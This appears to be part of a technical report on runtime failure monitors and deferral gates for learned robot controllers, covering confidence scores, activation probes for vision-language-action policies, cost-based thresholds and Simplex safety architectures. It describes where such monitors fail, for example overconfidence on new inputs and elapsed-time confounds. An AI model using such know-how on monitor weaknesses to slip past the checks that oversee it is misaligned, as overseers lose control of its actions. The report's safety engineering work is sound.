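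Gaus and colleagues report that, with the EGO4D threshold set for 80% coverage on complete recordings, the gate cut the error rate on damaged recordings from 38.8% to 11.5%. That is well below the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of predictions on undamaged data. If the gate still accepted 80% of cases, even a perfect confidence score could not have cut the error rate below 23.5%. Out of 1,000 predictions, 388 would be wrong, and deferring 200 of those would leave 188 errors among the other 800. Gaus and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the 11.5% should not count as evidence for gating.

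In the second test, they left a random fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether softmax entropy was higher for these new activities than for the familiar ones. It was not, with an AUROC of 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.49 on iAssist and 0.42 on GTEA. The classifier's average confidence on EGO4D was 0.738 for the new activities and 0.663 for the familiar ones. On iAssist, the figures were 0.989 and 0.985.

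A softmax can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input because it divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". A new activity that shares movements and objects with a known one gets that activity's label, and can get it with more confidence than a typical example of the known activity. Suppose a familiar input produces raw outputs of 2, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into a top probability of 0.79. A new input with the same features twice as strongly produces 4, 0 and 0, and a top probability of 0.96. The softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs, not on whether the training data contained anything similar.

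The AUROC also depends on how different the new activities are. When Gaus and colleagues left out the rarest activities on EGO4D instead of random ones, it rose to 0.67. But changes that introduce no new classes can also cause overconfidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers became confidently wrong as images were corrupted more severely, and also on tissue samples from a different hospital system.

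A separate novelty score could cover this gap, but a controller can succeed in novel situations and fail in familiar ones. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared a novelty detector with scores computed from the controller's own outputs. The tests covered 19 simulated environments, from grid mazes to tabletop manipulation, where a weaker policy could hand control to a stronger one but incurred a penalty for doing so. Scores from the weaker policy's outputs did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 of the 19. No method came first in more than three environments, and deferring at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Any score should therefore have to beat random deferral at the same coverage.

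### Scores for vision-language-action policies

OpenVLA, which controlled the arm in the battery tests, is a vision-language-action policy, or VLA. It builds each movement from tokens, using a softmax to choose each one from a fixed list. Entropy and least confidence can therefore be computed, but they work badly. *SAFE* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.54 for four token scores on OpenVLA in simulated household tasks, which is close to guessing. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), such scores mainly measure how spread out the policy's own choices are and do not capture noise in the surroundings.

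Other VLAs, such as π0 and π0.5, start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. They don't choose from a list of classes, so they have no softmax over actions. Engineers can instead sample several movements for the same scene and measure how much they differ, but variance can be high for good plans and low for bad ones. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, and half the samples go each way. The variance is 100 cm², although both plans are good. If a poor policy spreads its samples evenly over the middle 10 cm, the variance is only about 8 cm², although many of the samples hit the obstacle.

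*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy for this reason. Its method, FIPER, sorts the sampled movements into bins and measures how many bins the samples occupy and how evenly. With bins 1 cm wide, the two good plans have an entropy of 0.69 and the confused policy has 2.30, so the confused policy now correctly gets the higher score. Because these policies plan a *chunk* of several future steps at a time, FIPER adds up the entropy over the steps in the chunk.

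Chunks also let a monitor compare successive plans. If a policy plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and plans again, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a monitor that samples many plans each time the policy plans and measures how far successive sets differ over the overlap. A large difference suggests erratic behaviour. Römer and colleagues note that STAC can also raise the alarm when a policy is only choosing between two good options.

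FIPER combines its entropy score with a novelty score from random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to match its outputs on scenes from successful runs. The match is usually worse on unfamiliar scenes, so the distance between the two outputs measures novelty. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores stay high over a short period, because a policy may handle a new scene, and successful runs also include briefly uncertain movements.

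How a monitor combines scores over time also matters. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that averaging over a whole run can hide a short spike just before a failure, and instead uses the highest value within a sliding window. *LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that predicts the variance of its own actions and warns when this variance rises suddenly, not when it is high but steady. Across seven real-world tasks, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure, compared with 0.93 seconds without the model's general pretraining.

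### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small network, or a single linear formula, that reads the activations inside the policy. The policy has already computed these, so a probe adds very little delay. The probe in *SAFE* is trained on recordings of successful and failed runs and outputs a failure score. It had the best average AUROC in simulation, about 0.82 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones.

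*SAFE* marks every step of a failed run as a failure, even the early steps before anything had gone wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by training their probe so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest in a successful one, and scores within a failed run are higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The following results are for OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, some of which they kept out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

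| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Random network distillation | 0.526 | 0.509 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Consistency of successive plans (adapted STAC) | 0.665 | 0.624 |
| Distance from the average activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.670 | 0.513 |
| Distance to the nearest known activations | 0.758 | 0.639 |
| *SAFE* probe (the better of two) | 0.823 | 0.775 |
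| Park and colleagues' probe | 0.852 | 0.834 |

The distance scores were much less useful on new tasks, where everything is somewhat novel. On a real arm running π0.5, Park and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 0.97 in four tests, two of them on new tasks.

These rankings depend on the study. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also tested OpenVLA on the same ten simulated tasks, but random network distillation reached 0.715 and the better *SAFE* probe 0.687, the reverse of their order in the table. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.808, but its average alarm on failed runs came 81% of the way through, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the very end. *ReAP*'s own monitor, which scores both the current image and a prediction of how the scene will look after the proposed movement, had a balanced accuracy of 0.770 and an average alarm time of 33%.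 Each team ran its competitors' methods itself, and small differences in setup can evidently change the order. All these figures measure only failure prediction, which, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues argue, does not establish that acting on the alarms helps.

Most probes need recordings of failures, which may be dangerous or expensive to collect. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use only successful runs. Their linear probe estimates how much of the task remains, and the score is the difference between this estimate and what would be normal at that point:

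score at step t = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

In simulation with π0.5, the probe had an AUROC of 0.909 for whole runs and 0.900 on new tasks, while three novelty scores fell from 0.87–0.90 to 0.63–0.67. On a real arm, the probe's AUROC for individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be a few spilled beans that barely change the image. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 runs. The AUROC for coffee beans was 0.84 with varied training tasks that did not include pouring. The six task figures average 0.72, although the study reports 0.78.

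### Can the score beat a clock?

The progress score contains the elapsed time t, so even if the probe always gave the same estimate, the score would rise steadily and the monitor would only track time. Such a monitor would still do well in many tests, because a simulation typically stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. Any alarm that goes off late enough will therefore go off mostly in failed runs.

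*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an extreme case from simulated tabletop tasks, in which the number of planning steps alone separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Successful runs took a median of 13 steps and failed runs 28. A score that measures how much the policy's actions change when the instruction is reworded reached an AUROC of only 0.836 over whole runs. But at the first planning step, when all runs have the same step count, it was the only compared score that carried any information about the outcome.

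Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested this systematically. They replaced the score in existing monitors with the number of steps so far and kept the rest of the procedure. They also worked out the best any clock can do. An alarm at step τ catches exactly the runs that last longer than τ, so its balanced accuracy is

½ × (1 + share of successes over by step τ − share of failures over by step τ)

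A score based only on elapsed time can reach 0.975 if 95% of successful runs and no failed runs have ended by some step. The highest value such a score could reach was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs examined, some from real robots.

They then compared FIPER with a clock on the five tasks from FIPER's evaluation. The last column includes only runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length, where the clock necessarily scores 0.5.

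| Task | FIPER, whole runs | Clock, whole runs | FIPER, at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. FIPER's scores still reflect more than elapsed time. On a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, FIPER was clearly better on Stacking and Pretzel, and the clock was never significantly better. At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER did better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not on PushT.

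Li and colleagues confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated episodes of another VLA, GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued for the same time and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

Cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest means elapsed time no longer helps predict failure within that task. But when a test pools several tasks, the task itself can still predict failure, because some tasks fail much more often than others. In 500 simulated episodes published with *SAFE*, Li and colleagues predicted failure from the task alone with an AUROC of 0.843, while a token-probability score reached 0.634. They recommend reporting results for each task as well as the pooled figure, and comparing runs at the same moment while they are all still in progress.

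They also tested how much a camera-based novelty score adds to a monitor that already has the elapsed time and the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 simulated episodes of two tasks, the score raised the AUROC by 0.0035. They had decided beforehand that a gain under 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice.

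## Setting the threshold: autonomy against the cost of collisions

A score puts cases in order of risk, but engineers still have to decide how much risk the learned controller may take before the gate defers. Gaus and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost per decision on recorded data:

expected cost = cost of an error × executed risk × coverage + cost of a deferral × (1 − coverage)

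Lowering the uncertainty threshold normally reduces losses from the controller's mistakes but increases losses from interrupting it.

For a single decision, the same two costs give Chow's rule, with c equal to their ratio. If the controller has a probability p of being wrong, acting costs p × the cost of an error on average, so it is cheaper than deferring when

p < cost of a deferral / cost of an error

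If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the robot should act only when p is below 5%. Conversely, the corridor robot's threshold of 0.10 in the first section means its engineers were treating an error as ten times as bad as a deferral, whether or not they thought of it that way.

Sometimes even a correct action has a cost, such as battery charge. For this case, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold as (cost of deferral − cost of correct action) / (cost of error − cost of correct action). If a deferral costs 1, a correct action 0.2 and an error 20, the threshold is about 4%, compared with 5% if a correct action cost nothing.

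The costs and the probability must refer to the same unit. If a controller makes 20 decisions during one encounter, each with an independent 5% chance of error, it has a 64% chance of making at least one error. A threshold that makes sense for whole encounters would therefore be far too lax for single control steps.

### What the EGO4D figures imply

On the EGO4D recordings from head-worn cameras, the classifier was wrong in 36.5% of all cases and in 19.9% of the tenth where it was most confident. If a deferral carries a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of C, the average penalty per decision is 0.365 × C for always acting, 0.1 × 0.199 × C + 0.9 for acting only on the most confident tenth, and 1 for never acting.

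| Cost of an error | Always act | Act on the most confident 10% | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 7.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The 10% setting beats both always acting and never acting when the cost of an error, C, is between about 2.6 and 5.0. Both limits follow from the rule for single decisions. The most confident 10% of predictions had an error rate of 19.9%, so acting on them is better than deferring when C is below 1/0.199, or about 5.0. The overall error rate was 36.5%, so the other 90% must have had an error rate of 38.3%, and deferring them is better than acting when C is above 1/0.383, or about 2.6.

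Even between those limits, the gate's largest advantage over the better of the two simple options is only about 4.5%, when C is about 2.7. A coverage between 10% and 100% might do better, but the main problem is that the classifier's most confident predictions are still wrong a fifth of the time.

Gaus and colleagues computed the best threshold on EGO4D for six cost ratios from 0.5 to 20. The best threshold was 1.0 at low ratios, which accepts every prediction, and 0.236 at a ratio of 20. At that ratio, a gate beats never acting only if its executed risk is below 5%. The 0.236 threshold would therefore have to accept far fewer than a tenth of the predictions, which is close to switching the controller off.

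A more accurate controller changes this tradeoff much more than a better threshold could. The same kind of classifier was wrong in only about 3.5% of cases on iAssist, so always acting would be better than always deferring unless an error was more than about 29 times as bad as a deferral.

### A simulated passage

Mislabelling a recording has no physical consequences, so Gaus and colleagues also connected the EGO4D classifier to a simulated robot that has to go left, straight or right to get through a narrow passage. If the gate accepts the classifier's prediction, the robot carries out that manoeuvre, and a wrong one can cause a collision. Otherwise the robot waits safely and incurs a fixed penalty. They tested three separately trained copies of the classifier, repeating the scene 20 times with each.

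They used the recordings to set thresholds for coverages between 50% and 90%, then applied those thresholds in the simulation. From the least to the most autonomous setting, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the mean cost from 1.52 to 3.73. In a second test, they compared four scores at the same actual autonomy, with the robot acting in about 40% of cases. Collision rates and costs were nearly identical across the four scores, as the decisions had been on the recordings.

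Replacing the safe wait with driving straight on raised the collision rate and substantially raised the cost. The comparison between scores changed little, so a developer who tested only the scores would have missed the problem.

The simulation shows that the threshold can matter a great deal, but it is no guide to where to set it, because there was no physical robot and the link between activities and manoeuvres was arbitrary. Gaus and colleagues numbered the seven activities from 0 to 6 and assigned manoeuvres by the remainder after division by three, so activities 0, 3 and 6 all meant "left". Confusing activity 0 with activity 3 was harmless, while confusing it with activity 1 could cause a collision. The cost also rose with autonomy, so the sweep shows no best intermediate setting, and a robot that always waited might have had a lower cost than any setting tested.

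### When the fallback can also collide

The formula assumes that a deferral has a fixed cost and never ends in a collision. To remove that assumption, add the fallback's error rate on the cases it receives:

expected cost = cost of an error × executed risk × coverage + (cost of a deferral + cost of an error × fallback's error rate) × (1 − coverage)

For a single decision with a probability q that the fallback fails, the learned controller should act when

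p < q + cost of a deferral / cost of an error

With a cost ratio of 20 and a fallback that fails in 4% of cases, the robot should act whenever p is below 9%, compared with 5% if the fallback never failed. A worse fallback justifies more autonomy even if the controller is no better.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule in terms of expected losses, so the two kinds of failure can be weighted differently. Suppose the loss is 1 for a deferral, 20 for a collision while driving, and 10 for a collision while braking, because the robot is moving more slowly. With the same 4% failure rate, the limit for p is (1 + 0.04 × 10)/20, or 7%.

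In the corridor example from the first section, if the fallback collides in 4% of the deferred cases, the gate defers 50 times for each collision it avoids. The gate is therefore worthwhile only if a collision is more than 50 times as bad as a deferral. If the fallback never collides, this threshold falls to about 17 times.

If q is the same everywhere, engineers only have to raise the threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that a threshold on the first model's confidence is then still optimal, provided that confidence correctly reflects the model's chance of being right. The paper studies chains of classifiers in which a small model can pass a case to a larger one, but the same mathematics applies to a controller and its fallback. The threshold can fail when the second model does well on some cases and badly on others.

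Braking is a specialist in this sense. Suppose the controller has a 10% chance of colliding in an open ward, where braking is completely safe. In a corridor with fast stretchers, like the one Kim and colleagues simulated, suppose the chance of a collision is 20% with the controller and 30% with braking. With a cost ratio of 20, the robot should brake in the ward and drive on in the corridor. A gate that uses only the controller's confidence cannot do both, because any threshold that triggers braking at a 10% risk also triggers it at 20%.

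Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe cases in which neither model does better than guessing. Low confidence then triggers a deferral that has drawbacks but no benefit. For a robot, the equivalent would be a person stepping out so close that neither swerving nor braking could avoid a collision.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when there are several fallbacks and deferral is free, the best choice is the option with the lowest chance of error. If the options have different costs, the robot should add each option's cost to its expected cost of errors and choose the lowest total. In a made-up example, continuing has a 6% risk of collision and no other cost, braking has a 2% risk and costs 1, and calling a remote operator has a 0.5% risk and costs 3.

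| Cost of a collision | Continue | Brake | Call an operator | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.05 | Continue |
| 50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.25 | Brake |
| 200 | 12.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | Call an operator |

Real systems do not always calculate these totals. The humanoid robot in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* can complete a manoeuvre, abort it and stay upright, or fall in a way that limits the damage. A predictor estimates whether the robot can still complete the manoeuvre and, separately, whether it can still abort. The robot completes the manoeuvre if the first estimate is above its threshold, aborts if only the second is above its own, and otherwise falls. The developers chose both thresholds by experiment, so they weighed an abandoned manoeuvre against a damaged robot only implicitly.

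### Who sets the costs, and what an injury is worth

Gaus and colleagues leave the costs in the formula to whoever uses the robot, and developers often choose them by judgement. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, assigns a cost of 1 to straying more than 3 m from the direct path, 5 to coming within 0.8 m of an obstacle and 25 to a collision, and describes these ratios as "a reasonable engineering judgement".

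That may be adequate for a robot that bumps into shelves, but not for one that can injure people. Governments put prices on injuries when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The department's earlier guidance (2011) values injuries as fractions of the value of preventing a death, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. At the current value, a minor injury comes to about $43,000 and a serious one to about $1.5 million.

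Suppose a delivery robot causes $200 of damage in an average collision, with a 10% chance of a minor injury and a 0.1% chance of a serious one. The expected cost of a collision is about $200 for damage, $4,260 for minor injuries and $1,490 for serious ones, or $5,950 in total. Injuries account for most of this cost, even though about nine in ten collisions injure nobody. If each deferral costs $1 of a remote operator's time, the robot should act only when the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 6,000.

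The probability here is the probability of a collision, and most wrong decisions do not cause one. If 1 in 50 does, a wrong decision costs about $119 on average, and the robot may act when its chance of being wrong is below about 0.8%. Engineers who have a score for wrong decisions also need to know how often those decisions cause collisions.

A limit of 1 in 6,000 is also hard to verify. Even with no collisions, it would take about 18,000 encounters to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below that limit.

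Whoever sets the costs may not be the one harmed in a collision. A company that pays remote operators notices every deferral, but a pedestrian's injury may cost it only what its insurer charges. Public cost estimates include more. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator for trucks and buses, counts medical care, lost productivity, legal costs, emergency services, property damage and congestion, and adds a fraction of the value of a life for each injury. The cost of a deferral should also include congestion if a stopped robot blocks a corridor.

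Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lets companies reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE has no formula for this, but its rules of thumb put the cutoff at three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* multiplies all the benefits by this factor before comparing them with the costs. With a factor of ten, the delivery robot's limit would fall from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 60,000.

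Some people will not accept any exchange rate between injuries and operator time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two alternatives for costs that have no common unit. Engineers can cap the executed risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the executed risk. The paper proves that both lead to the same kind of gate as Chow's rule, which accepts a case when its expected risk is below a threshold.

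However, a cap on executed risk limits an average, so it can allow individual cases with risk well above the cap. In the corridor example, the controller's risk is 1% in 80% of encounters and 6% in the rest, which averages 2.0%. A cap of 2% would allow it to act in every encounter. With a cost ratio of 20 and a perfectly safe fallback, the cost rule would defer the 6% group. A cap on executed risk also ignores collisions under the fallback, so a limit meant to protect people should cover both the controller and the fallback. This report later covers methods that set a threshold to guarantee a maximum rate of missed failures.

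The costs do not have to be exact. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong choice between acting and deferring adds a cost only as large as the case's distance from the break-even point. If an error costs as much as 20 deferrals but the engineers assume 15, they set the threshold at a 6.7% chance of error instead of 5%. The robot then wrongly acts when the chance of error is between those values, and each such decision costs at most a third of a deferral more than deferring would. Leaving out injuries is a much bigger mistake, since it can change the cost ratio by a factor of 30, as in the delivery example.

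### Paying for caution with false alarms

Ferzana used the 1:5:25 costs to train a failure predictor, so that missing a higher-cost failure counted more. The predictor uses a short window of sensor readings to estimate whether something will go wrong in the next five seconds. It was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with a conventional controller. The table comes from 600 episodes, 108 of which ended in a collision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless windows that the predictor flagged.

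| Training | Collision warnings caught | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost weights | 0.850 | 0.235 | 2,745 |
| Fixed cost weights | 0.966 | 0.413 | 1,312 |
| Weights that also depend on the situation | 0.984 | 0.799 | 215 |

The third method looks best by far in the last column, but that column leaves out the cost of false alarms. The missed costs are averages over five test sets of about 12,000 windows each, of which about 10,200 were harmless. Fixed weights added about 1,800 false alarms per test set and reduced the missed cost by 1,433, so they were worthwhile if a false alarm cost less than about 0.8 on Ferzana's scale. The third method added almost 4,000 more false alarms and reduced the missed cost by a further 1,097, which was worthwhile only if a false alarm cost less than about 0.3. Several windows can belong to the same stop, so the false-alarm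 counts overstate the number of interruptions.

Most of the improvement came from more frequent alarms rather than better predictions. In a larger set of simulations, which had near-misses but no collisions, Ferzana adjusted the thresholds so that both weighted methods raised false alarms in about a third of harmless windows. At those thresholds, the situation-dependent weights caught 98.6% of near-misses and the fixed weights caught 98.4%. Ferzana considers fixed weights more practical for most robots.

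### One threshold or several

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) reports an early experiment on this question, in which a simulated car learned to drive on a busy highway. The car travelled at 60 mph among traffic moving at 20 to 40 mph, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. When its confidence was too low, the simulation paused and a human teacher chose the action, which the car added to its training data.

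They found three ways in which a single threshold can fail. It can trigger requests for help in cases the classifier already gets right, let through cases where two actions are hard to tell apart, or suit one action but not another whose training examples are more spread out. They therefore computed a separate threshold for each learned boundary between actions. They tested the classifier on examples held back from training and set each threshold to the classifier's average confidence on the examples it got wrong at that boundary. The number of components in the classifier's model varied between 9 and 41 during training, too many for anyone to set the thresholds by hand.

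| Thresholds | Demonstrations needed | Time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| One, set by hand | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Several, computed | 504 | 1.9% |

Compared with the best of several single thresholds, the computed thresholds halved both the teacher's work and the collisions. But the collision figures come from 1,000 time steps of driving after training, when the car no longer asked for help, so they do not show how well a gate protects a car in use. The computed thresholds had improved what the car learned by changing which demonstrations it requested. The difference in collisions was only 19 time steps, or about four seconds of driving.

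Most of the remaining collisions happened when the car merged too close to another vehicle. Its confidence in these decisions was high, so it did not request help. Collisions fell to zero only when the teacher could also correct mistakes after seeing them, which took 703 demonstrations in total. The threshold calculation also ignores how serious a mistake is, so one that scratches the paint affects the average as much as one that kills someone.

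Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, give a theoretical reason for using a separate threshold for each class. One threshold would be enough if a classifier's probabilities were exactly right. But if the classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too many cases of the first and too few of the second. They report a proof that, at any given reject rate, some set of per-class thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as a single threshold does.

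Finding those thresholds is harder because each one needs its own examples of errors, and a robot that rarely fails may have very few for each action. Fumera and colleagues compared separate thresholds with a single threshold on satellite-style images of farmland with five types of ground cover. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every reject rate they tried. But they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with five thresholds to adjust over the method with one.

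A second reason is that an error does more damage in some situations than in others. If the damage from a collision grows with the square of the speed, a robot allowed to act when its chance of error is below 5% at 2 m/s could be allowed to act below 20% at 1 m/s. Ferzana's weights apply a similar idea during training, multiplying the penalty for a failure by up to four depending on speed, distance to obstacles and sensor noise. But distance and sensor noise mainly affect how likely a collision is, and the predictor already uses them to estimate that. Including them in the penalty risks counting them twice.

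*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) used different thresholds for different services in a study of software agents, which carry out tasks on computers. A model estimates the probability that an action can go ahead without asking the user, and the agent asks if that probability is below the threshold. The threshold that best balanced needless questions against failures to ask when necessary was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The calculation treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad on every service. An operator who thinks failing to ask is worse than asking needlessly in a password manager would need a threshold above 0.78.

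A threshold that works for one controller can also fail on another. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings and measured how well scores computed from the agents' own outputs predicted collisions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. Below 0.5, the agent is more likely to collide when the score indicates more trust, so a gate would tend to defer the wrong cases at any threshold. When the analysis excluded places where the agent had already got stuck, the agents' own scores had AUROCs of 0.478 to 0.645, compared with 0.714 to 0.851 for depth measurements. For these agents, distance to the nearest obstacle was a better basis for a gate than a tuned confidence threshold.

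## Switching control in a moving robot, and switching back

However well engineers choose the threshold, an alarm is useless if it comes after the last moment at which the fallback could have prevented the accident. Suppose a robot travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react to an alarm and brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.6 m

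If the alarm comes when an obstacle is 1.5 m away, the robot hits it at about 0.6 m/s, however accurate the alarm is. Travelling at 1 m/s, the same robot would stop within 0.55 m, almost a metre short of the obstacle. The deadline for switching depends on speed, delay and brakes, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

### How a Simplex gate decides

The Simplex architecture builds this deadline into its gate, the decision module. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines *admissible* states as those that satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit. The state of a robot 1.5 m from a wall and approaching it at 2 m/s is admissible, because the robot has not hit anything, but not recoverable.

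At every control step, the gate does the following:

1. It reads the robot's state and the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. It works out which states that action could lead to by the next step.
3. If all of them are recoverable, it lets the action through.
4. If any of them is not, it gives control to the fallback.

The fallback then starts from the current state, which the previous check found recoverable. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, as long as the gate uses the correct state and an accurate model of how the robot moves.

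*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to do the check. The gate can simulate one step, if the model predicts the next state exactly. If not, it can compute the set of all states the robot might reach. It can also skip the prediction and shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one step. In the braking example, the robot covers 0.2 m in each 0.1 s step, so the gate would have to switch at 1.8 m instead of 1.6 m. Shrinking the set takes almost no computation, but the gate then switches even if the learned controller was about to brake anyway.

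In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, a small rover drives among obstacles. The gate simulates one step and switches to the fallback if the nearest obstacle would then be closer than the braking distance plus 0.21 m. That limit is 0.41 m at the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s and 0.26 m at half that speed.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) shrank the set instead. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path on a pavement about 2 m wide. They ran the fallback, a simple steering rule, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Among the states they counted as recoverable, the largest deviation was 0.681 m. The robot can move 0.05 m in one control step, so they subtracted that to get a limit of 0.631 m.

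The margin is sometimes left out. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate for a real pendulum that a neural network balances upright. The researchers left out the one-step prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was already cautious. This never caused a failure in their experiments, but they acknowledge that one bad command could in principle take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the gate reacts.

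### What state checks and confidence scores each miss

A Simplex gate checks whether the fallback can still save the robot, while a confidence gate estimates whether the learned controller is likely to be wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. The gate on the paper's one-tenth-scale racing cars computes everywhere the car could go in the next moments and switches if any of that area overlaps an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. It works with any controller because it uses only the effects of the controller's actions.

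A state-based gate allows any mistake that the fallback could still correct, such as a turn into the wrong ward. If the sensors miss a glass door, every state in front of the door looks recoverable. The predictions can also be wrong. Musau and colleagues assume that the other car will keep its speed and direction, so the gate would not account for a sudden swerve.

A confidence gate might catch the wrong turn, but it misses mistakes the controller makes with high confidence, and it may defer when an error would do no harm. A novelty score might flag an unfamiliar scene that the obstacle detector has misread.

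A robot can use both the state check and the confidence alarm, and defer if either one triggers. Because the state check keeps the robot recoverable at every step, the fallback always has enough room when a confidence alarm comes, as long as the robot's estimate of its state is right. In the braking example, the robot would already have been braking when the alarm came at 1.5 m. The gate can also widen its safety margin to allow for uncertainty. If the robot's estimate of an obstacle's distance may be off by 0.3 m, the gate can switch at 2.1 m instead of 1.8 m.

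Nesti and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and novelty detection to their gate but leave this to future work. They tested a state-based gate on a real rover in a corridor about 20 m long. As obstacles get closer, the gate limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gate triggered a stop within 0.1 s, the interval between the rover's laser scans.

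They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the neural network's commands after the network had computed them. The gate capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. A confidence score would probably have helped little, since changing the commands afterward would not have lowered it. These demonstrations used a real machine but had too few runs to give a failure rate.

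The rover also shows how false alarms limit a state-based gate. Nesti and colleagues made the safety zones at the sides smaller than the one in front because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup plan while the robot runs

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is difficult for anything much more complicated than braking. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan just before the robot might need it:

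1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan, ending in something the robot can keep doing safely, such as standing still.
3. The gate simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and from then on, the gate stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the gate keeps the old plan.
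5. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan.

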